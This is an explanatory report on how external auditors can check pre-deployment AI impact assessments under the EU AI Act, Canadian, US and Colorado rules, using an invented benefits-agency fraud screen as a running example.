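# External auditing of pre-deployment AI impact assessments: documents, access and limits

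## Impact assessments before deployment and who checks them

In an AI impact assessment, the people responsible for a system describe, before it goes into use, whom it may harm, how badly, and what they will do about it. Governments ask for these assessments mostly where software helps make decisions that seriously affect an individual, such as those about benefits, loans, jobs, asylum claims or police stops. Similar requirements predate those for AI. Since 1970, United States law has required federal agencies to study how a dam or highway will affect its surroundings before they build it, and European data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment before risky uses of personal data. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the European Union's AI assessment to the data protection assessment and to earlier human rights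 assessments. The European Parliament added the AI assessment to a bill otherwise modelled on product-safety law.

Usually one organisation, the provider, builds or sells an AI system, and another, the deployer, uses it on people. They may be the same body, but a town council or a bank often buys its software. The deployer normally writes the impact assessment, since the harm depends so much on what the deployer does with the output. An external auditor is a person or body outside both organisations who checks their claims against evidence.

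An impact assessment is different from a test of the model, though the two are easily confused. In a test, someone runs the model on a set of cases, records the outputs and computes a figure such as an error rate. The writer of an impact assessment may use that figure, but most of the rest can't come from testing the model because it concerns the organisation, such as whether staff have time to question the model's output, how a person complains and who had the authority to stop the launch. Two agencies can use the same model, with the same test results, and one can do far more harm with it, for instance because it stops a person's payments on the day the model flags them, while the other waits for the outcome of an inquiry.

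### An invented example

Consider an invented case. A benefits agency in an EU country buys a model that screens 40,000 claims a year for fraud. The model flags some claims as suspicious and lets the others through. Before launch the agency writes an impact assessment, in which it makes three claims:

- Wrongful-flag rates for native-born and foreign-born claimants differ by less than 2 percentage points.
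- A caseworker reviews every flag.
- The agency's own rules barred the launch unless the condition on wrongful-flag rates held.

The wrongful-flag rate is the share of honest claimants whom the system flags. Suppose the model flags 5 of every 100 honest native-born claimants and 6.5 of every 100 honest foreign-born ones. The gap is then 1.5 points, and the agency's statement is true. Even with a gap that small, the model flags 150 more of every 10,000 honest foreign-born claimants than it would at the native-born rate.

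The agency's statement about wrongful flags concerns the model's behaviour, so someone could test it. The statement about caseworkers concerns what people do every day, and the one about the launch concerns a past decision by managers. All three appear in the same document and look equally reliable.

### What Article 27 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a use can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. Article 27 requires certain deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use.

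Under the amended wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, the duty to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that doesn't provide public services therefore has no duty to write a FRIA when it uses AI to sift job applicants, even though employment is an Annex III area.

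The invented benefits agency is a public body, so the only doubt is whether its fraud screen counts as high-risk, and it would be hard to argue that it does not. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission gives a very similar example of a high-risk system: software that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud before a human case handler takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag by itself exposes the claimant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, whoever takes the final decision. This answers a possible objection from vendors that a fraud screen does not decide anyone's eligibility. The Act's exemption for fraud detection would not help them either, because in the list of uses in McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* it applies only to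 credit scoring. The Commission's guidelines on classification were a non-binding draft when it presented them in May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act bindingly.

Article 27 requires the assessment to contain six things. The right-hand column shows how the invented agency might meet each requirement.

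| Point | What the deployer must describe | What the invented agency might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The model screens claims for fraud and passes suspicious ones to a caseworker |
| (b) | The period and the frequency of use | Continuous use, on 40,000 claims a year |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect | All claimants, and foreign-born claimants in particular |
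| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed | The model may flag honest people; wrongful-flag rates for the two groups differ by less than 2 points |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use | A caseworker reviews every flag |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A complaints procedure, and an internal rule that barred launch unless the gap was under 2 points |

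Points (a) to (f) require only descriptions from the deployer. They do not oblige it to measure anything, set a threshold, or abandon the launch if the risks turn out to be large. The invented agency has done more than it had to. Under (d), it could have written that "the system may treat foreign-born claimants less favourably", which would probably satisfy the wording but leave an auditor with almost nothing to check. This gives agencies an unfortunate incentive to be vague, because committing to a number exposes them to the risk of being found wrong.

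Point (d) also matters because the agency bought its model and, under the Act, is expected to draw on information that the provider must supply. The figure of less than 2 points may therefore come from the vendor's tests on the vendor's data, and the agency may have copied it in good faith without being able to explain how it was calculated.

The rest of Article 27 gives the deployer considerable discretion. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. It must update the information during use if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed, so it judges for itself whether anything has changed. Where a data protection impact assessment already covers some of the required content, the deployer may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. The earlier version of the Act provided that the FRIA should "complement" the data protection assessment;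 the new wording makes it easier to merge the two. An auditor may then have to piece the assessment together from several documents written by different people for different purposes.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and submits a completed template. An exception applies to systems that an authority has allowed onto the market under an emergency derogation, for example on grounds of public security. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and in most areas the entry includes a summary of the FRIA's findings. Article 27 contains no approval step, so the deployer does not have to wait for a reply before using the system. The article also does not require the regulator to read the filing.

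### Who has to check

Article 27 does not require an outside audit. The Act has a separate procedure for certifying high-risk systems, called the conformity assessment, which comes from the product-safety side of the law. The provider is responsible for this assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. In some industries, a manufacturer needs a notified body for the assessment, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to examine products.

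Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas certify their own compliance through "internal control", a procedure in which no notified body takes part. Those areas cover systems for benefits, credit, hiring, asylum and policing. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, none of which requires anyone outside the provider to see the technical documentation. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design and development of the system agree with that documentation.

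Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. High-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules follows the procedures in those rules, which may involve an outside examiner.

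The Commission can later extend outside examination to the other seven areas without a new law from Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. Few organisations can do this kind of examination, so capacity is a real constraint. Even much wider use of notified bodies would leave the FRIA largely unexamined, because a notified body examines the provider's system and paperwork and does not visit the benefits agency to see whether caseworkers review the flags.

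In the invented agency's case, the vendor has certified its own model, the agency has written its own FRIA, and a regulator has received a copy. The regulator can investigate and demand documents, but Article 27 does not require it to. An external auditor comes in before launch only if the agency invites one or if a contract, a funder or some other law calls for one.

### When the duty begins, and the draft template

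None of this is binding yet. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explain that technical standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and certification arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected.

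Civil society groups opposed the delay. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) objects that the change postpones protection people need now, and predicts that providers of non-compliant systems will rush them to market before the rules apply. The transitional rules give that prediction some support. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market or in service before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented agency puts its model into service in November 2027 and nobody redesigns it, the agency has until August 2030 to produce a FRIA, while a bank that does the same with a credit-scoring model has no deadline.

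On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment and opened it for comment until 15 January 2027. The template is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. An accompanying notice explains which deployers have to make an assessment, when they have to make it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once it is published, and the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

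A common form should help auditors compare agencies' answers, but it could also encourage box-ticking. This is a concern because many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, according to a summary by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), of a December 2025 report from the Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA based the report on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. A questionnaire would help such people somewhat by listing what to cover, but it would not give them the skill to assess or reduce the risks. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, said in the agency's press release that simplifying regulation is welcome "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

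More detailed methods exist, but none binds the invented agency. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the work in five phases. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises researchers with EU funding, though the note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that an assessor using this method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible, because an agency could otherwise offset a serious risk of discrimination with a few trivial risks to other rights and report a moderate overall result.

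### Canada and the US federal government

Canada has the longest experience with a compulsory assessment of this kind. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into production. Some questions raise a risk score, such as those on how vulnerable the clients are, how reversible the decision is and what data the system uses. Others give credit for safeguards such as consultation and data-quality checks. If the department earns at least 80% of the available credit, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The final percentage places the system on one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale, and the level determines what else the department must do.

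From level II upwards, those further duties include peer review. The department must consult at least one qualified expert, or two at level IV, and publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. (Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.) It must also publish the questionnaire results on the government's open-data portal. Canada goes further than Article 27 on both counts. However, the reviewer need not be fully independent, because the directive accepts experts from another government institution and contractors paid by the department, as well as academics and researchers from non-governmental organisations. And since the department answers the questionnaire, it has a large say in its own impact level, and so in whether it needs a reviewer.

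In the United States the main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies and their "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deployment the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment, which has to cover:

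- the purpose and the expected benefit of the system
- the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- the costs
- the plan for reassessment
- the results of an independent review
- a signed acceptance of the risk

The agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the systems that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

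The independent review in M-25-21 is internal. The reviewer must not have worked directly on the system but belongs to the same agency, and so is not an external auditor under the definition above. An internal reviewer has no trade-secret dispute to settle and has colleagues who can explain what happened. But the reviewer and the project team answer to the same leadership, which may badly want the launch. The signed acceptance of risk may prove more useful than the review to an outsider who comes along later, because it records who made the decision. Article 27 does not require such a signature. The American rule on publication is weaker than the Canadian one, because agencies publish inventories of their AI uses but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

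### Colorado's repeal

Colorado went furthest towards requiring AI impact assessments from private businesses in general, but it repealed the requirement before it took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems, including companies, to carry out impact assessments and run a risk management programme from June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB26-189, which replaced the Act with a narrower law.

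The case for repeal was mainly about the burden of compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) recounts that Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" on the day he signed the original Act, and that he set up a working group to revise it. Industry pushed hard against the law. The AI company xAI sued in federal court to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement during the case. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws and the EU was postponing its own.

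The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the litigation delays it. It relies on disclosure. A deployer must tell people when it uses automated technology in a consequential decision, and after an adverse outcome it has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

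The case for keeping the assessments starts from the original Act's purpose of preventing algorithmic discrimination. Notices and appeals address one person's case at a time, and only after the harm. A foreign-born claimant who appeals a wrongful flag may well win, but will not learn how often the system wrongly flags foreign-born people. Someone has to look across all the decisions to find that out, and the impact assessment would have required the deployer to do so before launch.

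Goodwin's lawyers think the loss is smaller than it looks. Under the new law, developers and deployers are each liable for their own share of fault in discrimination cases and cannot shift that liability to each other by contract. Both therefore have a reason to test their systems and keep records, to show that they took reasonable care. Some deployers may also still need an assessment under the state's privacy law. This argument is plausible for large firms with something to lose in court. It is less reassuring for auditors, because a company that writes an assessment as a legal defence has every reason to keep it confidential until it needs it. Since the duty never took effect, neither side has evidence of what the assessments would have cost or prevented.

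Even the notices might not apply to a fraud screen like the one in the invented example. The new Colorado law covers decisions about public benefits, but its definition of a consequential decision excludes certain uses of automated technology for fraud prevention. In the EU, the Commission treats nearly the same use as high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a person's benefits.

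## What an impact assessment claims and what it means to verify it

If the benefits agency invites an external auditor, the auditor will have to start by separating the impact assessment into claims. A claim here is a single statement that someone can check on its own. One sentence may contain several. "We tested the model before launch and found it fair to all groups" contains an account of what the agency did, a measurement, and a judgement about what counts as fair, and the auditor needs different evidence for each.

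### Five kinds of claim

Most statements in an impact assessment are of one of these kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence for or against it | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The model screens every new claim and uses no data on nationality | System settings, the contract, a walk through the process with staff | The description did or did not match the system on the day of the inspection |
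| Measurement | In tests, the wrongful-flag rates of the two groups differed by 1.5 points | The test data and code, and a repeat of the test | The figure is right or wrong for those data and that version of the model |
| Forecast | Few honest claimants will wait more than a week for their money | Pilot results, experience with similar systems, staffing plans; later, the actual waiting times | The agency did or did not have good grounds for expecting this |
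| Value judgement | The burden on honest claimants is proportionate to the fraud prevented | The facts, reasons and legal standards behind the judgement | Disputed (see below) |
| Account of procedure | The head of the agency approved the assessment before launch | Dated minutes, emails and signatures, and interviews with those present | The event did or did not happen, on that date and with those people |

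Forecasts matter most in a document that the agency writes before anyone has used the system. They are also awkward to verify, because a careful forecast can turn out wrong and a careless one right. Accountants have the same trouble with companies' profit forecasts. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets international rules for checking statements other than historical accounts. Under this standard, an accountant may conclude that a company properly prepared its forecast according to stated criteria. That conclusion is about the method and does not guarantee the profits.

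### Sorting the agency's three claims

The invented agency's first claim is that wrongful-flag rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. Before launch the model has not screened any live claims, so the figure can only come from a test on old cases. Most readers will take it as a statement about the 40,000 claims a year to come, which makes it a forecast. An auditor can repeat the test and confirm a gap of 1.5 points on the old cases, but this doesn't show whether next year's claimants will resemble last year's. The auditor's report should make clear whether its conclusion extends to next year's claimants.

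The limit of 2 points also involves an unstated value judgement. If the model flags 5% of honest native-born claimants, a 2-point gap means it flags honest foreign-born claimants 40% more often, whereas if the native-born rate were 20%, the same gap would mean only 10% more often. Somebody at the agency decided this much inequality was tolerable, and no test of the model can show that they were right.

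"A caseworker reviews every flag" is also in the present tense, but before launch it is a plan, and so a forecast of what staff will do. It becomes a description only once the system is running and there are case files to compare it with. An auditor can sometimes use arithmetic to show before launch that the plan is unrealistic. Suppose the model flags 6% of all claims, which is 2,400 a year, or about ten per working day. If the agency has assigned one caseworker for two hours a day, each flag gets 12 minutes. That is enough time to open the file and click "confirm", but probably not enough to phone the claimant. The auditor can conclude that the agency has not provided for the review it describes, but not that caseworkers will confirm flags without checking them.

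The claim that internal rules barred the launch unless the condition held is about procedure. It asserts that a rule existed before the launch decision and that it bound the managers. A dated document can help show that the rule existed by then. Showing that it bound the managers is harder, because that requires evidence that they could not waive it, for example by email.

### Four meanings of "verified"

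When an organisation announces that outsiders have verified its impact assessment, readers may take this to mean any of the following:

- The claims are true.
- The document leaves out nothing important.
- The organisation did the work properly and in time.
- The assessment affected the decision.

An auditor could answer yes to any one of these and no to the other three.

An assessment whose claims are all true can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the agency accurately reports the gap of 1.5 points between native-born and foreign-born claimants, but omits a test showing that the model flagged 11% of honest disabled claimants. The IAASB treats omissions as misstatements, which seems right, but they are much harder to find than false figures because the auditor cannot start from the document. The auditor has to draw up a separate list of what the document should contain, using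 the six points of Article 27, the make-up of the agency's claimants, complaints about earlier systems and the raw test results, and then look for gaps. Accountants do something similar when a client wants assurance on only part of its activities, by considering whether the client has left out bigger programmes with worse results. No such list is ever complete, so a finding that nothing important was omitted deserves less confidence than a finding that a figure is correct.

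Whether the organisation did the work properly depends on how it reached its claims, so an assessment can fail this test even if every sentence in it is true. The football club FC Barcelona produced a risk assessment for its use of biometric data from more than 140,000 members, but Spain's data protection authority still fined it €500,000. According to VinciWorks' *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona*, the regulator concluded that the document resembled a data protection impact assessment in form but not in substance.

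The agency can also report a correct figure without doing the work behind it, for example by copying the figure of 1.5 points from its vendor. An auditor may later repeat the test and get 1.5, but under the accountants' standard, whoever makes a statement needs their own reasonable basis for it, and the auditor's check is no substitute. An assessment finished a week after launch may be accurate, complete and careful, but it came too late to help the people the model flagged in that first week.

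An excellent assessment can also go unused. The best evidence that it influenced the decision is something the agency changed because of it, such as a later launch date, a dropped data field or a second caseworker. If nothing changed, the auditor learns little, since a well-designed system may not have needed changes. The auditor can often establish that the managers had the assessment before they decided, but can only guess what they would have done without it.

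### Rating harm to rights

Value judgements are the hardest claims to audit. Article 27 provides no scale for the seriousness of a harm. Mantelero (2024) tries to make the judgement more tractable by splitting it into smaller ones. For each right separately, the assessor rates four things on a four-level scale from low to very high:

- probability, or how likely the harm is
- exposure, or how much of the affected population it could reach
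- gravity, or how serious it would be
- effort, or how hard it would be for people to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

The assessor then uses a series of matrices to combine probability and exposure into likelihood, gravity and effort into severity, and likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. After planning measures to reduce the harm, the assessor rates it again. A Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, sets out the tables in this order. It combines the rights assessment with a data protection assessment, and the fundamental rights part takes up only the last five of its 64 pages.

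Each matrix has sixteen cells, and someone has to decide, for example, whether very high gravity and low effort make for high or medium severity. Mantelero wants assessors to record how they made these decisions. This record is valuable to an auditor because an agency could otherwise adjust the matrix until the result was "medium".

Mantelero also keeps the balancing of interests separate from the rating. Savings from detecting fraud may help justify a burden on claimants, but they don't lighten it, so they cannot lower its rating. This is part of the objection to single-score schemes. In the Canadian questionnaire, for instance, credit for safeguards lowers the whole risk score, whichever risk the safeguards address. Mantelero makes related criticisms of a Dutch method and of a 2021 proposal for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy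 and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) has since published a fuller version, so criticism of the proposal may no longer apply.

Two conscientious assessors could look at identical test results and choose opposite ends of the rating scale unless they first agree what they are rating. For the right to non-discrimination in the invented case, one might rate the chance that the model wrongly flags a given honest foreign-born claimant, which sounds low at 6.5%. The other might rate the chance that it wrongly flags at least some such claimants in a year, which is practically 100%. Exposure is ambiguous in the same way, since all foreign-born claimants go through the screen but few of the honest ones get a flag.

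In a project that Mantelero led, the Catalan data protection authority tried the method on four real areas of use: education, worker management, access to healthcare, and welfare services. Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that people with a suitable background could complete at least the first round with limited effort. This suggests that the workload is manageable, although the report comes from Mantelero's own university. It does not show whether two teams would give the same system the same ratings, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

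### Can an auditor check a rating?

One can reasonably argue that an auditor can check only the reasoning behind a rating. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as an evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. No such standard fixes the point at which medium gravity becomes high. The IAASB requires criteria that let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, and it rules out "vague descriptions of expectations". An auditor who changes the agency's "medium" to "high" may therefore be replacing one opinion with another. The auditor also knows less than the agency about its claimants and was not elected to weigh fraud against hardship. On this view, the auditor should confirm only that the agency defined its levels, applied them consistently to the facts and gave its reasons.

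Under that approach, an absurd rating would pass if it were well argued. Suppose the agency rates the gravity of a wrongful flag as low, while its own files show that a flag stops payments for six weeks to households with no savings. That rating is wrong on any ordinary understanding of "low". Courts rule on whether interferences with rights are proportionate, and their judgments provide some settled cases for comparison. Accountants also reach conclusions on evaluative matters, such as the IAASB's example of whether a hospital's emergency department gives value for money if it meets three criteria and narrowly misses a fourth. Mantelero's 2026 guidance for EU-funded research includes a separate questionnaire for reviewers, which suggests that reviewers can contribute something useful.

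An auditor could test the rating more directly by asking several qualified people to rate the same evidence without seeing the agency's answers. If they all choose high or very high, the agency will need a very good explanation for "low". If their ratings vary widely, the rating depends heavily on who does it, and the auditor should report that.

So an auditor can probably reject a rating that the evidence rules out, but cannot certify that a rating is correct. When the choice is between medium and high, the auditor can often check only the reasons given for it. A rating also does not establish whether the interference is lawful. If the fraud screen discriminates illegally, a "medium" rating does not excuse it, so an auditor who accepts that rating as well reasoned should avoid wording that suggests legal clearance.

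### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can examine a claim more or less thoroughly, even one that anyone could check, such as an error rate. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor intends a conclusion to give its readers. Accountants offer two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the agency's statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is wrong. People outside the profession may read this as full approval, but it means only that the accountant found no serious problem in a limited amount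 of work. Neither level is a guarantee, because the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to nil, as the accountancy body ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains.

In the invented case, an auditor giving limited assurance on the flag reviews might ask the head of the casework unit how the reviews work, read the written procedure and see whether the staffing looks plausible. These steps would not be enough for reasonable assurance, which requires the accountant to understand the client's relevant internal controls and confirm that they are in place by some means other than asking the staff responsible. For a system already in a pilot, that could mean sitting with caseworkers or drawing a sample of flagged files.

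Two rules in the standard would be worth copying for AI. An accountant's inability to get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance. And a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. An agency therefore could not make a claim like "we treat claimants with respect" verifiable by asking for limited assurance instead. Somebody would first have to spell out what the claim means.

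### Which errors matter

Auditors focus on material errors. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement or omission is material if someone could reasonably expect it to influence decisions that the report's intended users make using the information. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, but an auditor giving limited assurance does less work to find errors.

Size is only part of materiality. If the agency reports a gap of 1.5 points and the true figure is 1.6, the error probably wouldn't change anyone's decision. If it reports 1.9 and the true figure is 2.1, the error is only slightly larger, but under the agency's own rule a gap of 2.1 should have stopped the launch. The IAASB suggests that the auditor may need to do more work when a result is so close to a limit, even before finding a mistake. Its example is a test that finds a 9% error rate where the criteria allow 10%. Several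 small errors can also add up to a material one.

Other factors on the IAASB's list suit rights assessments well, such as how many people the matter affects, whether the error was intentional and whether it bears on compliance with the law. The reference to "intended users" suits them less well. A company's accounts are for people who use them to make decisions, such as investors. Most claimants will never read the impact assessment, and they can't take their claims to another benefits agency if they dislike it. If the auditor treats only the agency's managers and the regulator as users, an omission about a group of 90 claimants may look immaterial because it would not have changed those users' decisions, even though the missing information may be the only part that matters to the 90 claimants. Before work starts, the auditor and the agency should agree in the terms of the audit that harm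 to a small group can be material.

### The AI Assurance Levels

ISAE 3000 applies to almost any subject, from greenhouse gas statements to hospital performance, so it gives no specific guidance on examining an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

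| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly by sending inputs and studying outputs | Most of the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more, with internal records, staff interviews and repeats of the company's tests | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in areas outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
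| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Little beyond the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in that cryptography |

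Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice but concede that it would not count as an audit in some other fields. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

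Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out secret training runs, an AAL-3 auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can produce proof of what it ran, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The organisational obstacles are that a company would have to open its safety decisions and internal messages to outsiders for years, and somebody other than the company would have to pay. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

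The names can cause confusion because "limited assurance" is also an accounting term. An accountant can give limited assurance on a single number, while an AAL combines the audit's length, how much of the company it covers, how much access the auditor has and how far the auditor allows for deception. An audit report that offers "limited assurance" should specify which scale it uses.

Much of the upper half of the scale is irrelevant to a benefits agency. Nobody suspects the agency of secretly training a model, so there is little reason to account for its computing power. The scale also assumes that one company holds most of the evidence, whereas here the vendor has the model and its test results, and the agency has access to the caseworkers and claimants. The scale is little help in deciding whether a burden on claimants is proportionate. A fraud screen is far simpler than a frontier model,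 so auditing it should cost much less than these estimates.

The practice that carries over best is listing, next to each conclusion, what the auditor took on trust and what the audit could not have detected. Brundage and colleagues also describe what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. At the invented agency, an auditor might confirm the 1.5-point gap for new claims without learning that the agency also runs the model on renewals, or find the model acceptable but overlook that the agency stops payments on the day of the flag.

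AAL-2 is about the right ambition for the agency. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions at that level is that the auditor repeated the company's internal tests and confirmed that it had followed its release gate, the internal conditions for going ahead. This is close to what the agency would like an auditor to confirm about its wrongful-flag rates and its launch rule. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, which is a riskier assumption for the agency than for a frontier company. Hiding a training run would take great effort, but a manager at the agency could write the launch rule after the launch and backdate it in five minutes.

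## The documents and records an auditor needs

To check the agency's three claims, an auditor needs records of how the vendor built and tested the model and how the agency prepared to use it. The table lists the main records for a system of this kind. The right-hand column shows whether the AI Act already requires the vendor to produce each one, based on the list of technical documentation in the European Commission's *Annex IV*.

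| Record | What an auditor can check with it | Required by Annex IV? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and legal basis | The vendor designed the model for benefit claims, and the law lets the agency use it that way | Purpose yes, legal basis no |
| Origin, selection and labelling of the data | The test cases resemble the agency's claimants, and "fraud" means the same in both | Yes, as a description |
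| Model version and change history | The test results belong to the model that the agency is about to use | Yes for the vendor's changes, no for the agency's settings |
| Full test results, including discarded runs | The reported gap of 1.5 points is typical and not the best of several | Partly |
| Reasons for the metrics and thresholds | Somebody chose the 2-point limit for a reason, and before seeing the results | Metrics yes, the agency's limit no |
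| Consultation with affected people | The agency asked claimants about the risks and used the answers | No |
| Caseworkers' instructions and training | Caseworkers know how to question a flag and may overrule it | The vendor's instructions yes, the agency's training no |
| Complaints and incident logs | The complaints procedure works, and the assessment covers known problems | Only a plan for monitoring after launch |

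The auditor will also want the minutes and sign-offs of the launch decision, which are harder to interpret than anything in the table.

An auditor needs the records of discarded test runs because results vary by chance. Suppose a model's true wrongful-flag rates are 5% for native-born claimants and 7.5% for foreign-born ones, a gap of 2.5 points that exceeds the agency's 2-point limit. The vendor tests the model on 8,000 honest native-born claimants and 2,000 honest foreign-born ones. A single test has about a 22% chance of showing a gap under 2 points. If the vendor runs five such tests on fresh samples and reports only the lowest result, the chance rises to about 70%. Every figure in the report may be accurate, so the auditor would need to see the other four runs to detect the problem.

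To check consultation, the auditor should compare what claimants said with what the agency wrote afterwards, because an attendance list proves very little. If a claimants' group warned that people often miss the ten-day deadline for answering a flag, the agency should either deal with that risk in the assessment or explain there why it is small.

A new system has no complaints before launch, so the auditor has to look at complaints about any pilot and about the procedure the model replaces. These are good evidence of what the agency already knew when it listed the risks.

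### What Annex IV and ISO/IEC 42005 leave out

Annex IV covers the model itself in detail. The vendor must explain its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people the system will be used on. It must describe where the training data came from and how it was labelled, give the system's accuracy for specific groups, and justify its performance metrics. The most useful items for an auditor are the test logs and all test reports, which must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the vendor to prepare all this documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and to keep it up to date.

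On a strict reading, "all test reports" and the logs would cover every run, including those with poor results. But a vendor could answer that an exploratory run produced no report, and Annex IV does not define a test log. Annex IV also requires a description of the test data rather than the data themselves, so an auditor may be unable to recalculate any results even if the vendor complies fully.

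Most of the other gaps in the table arise because Annex IV describes a product, while much of the harm depends on how the buyer uses it. Smaller vendors may also supply the documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. That concession is sensible, but it may well cover a company that sells fraud screens to benefits agencies.

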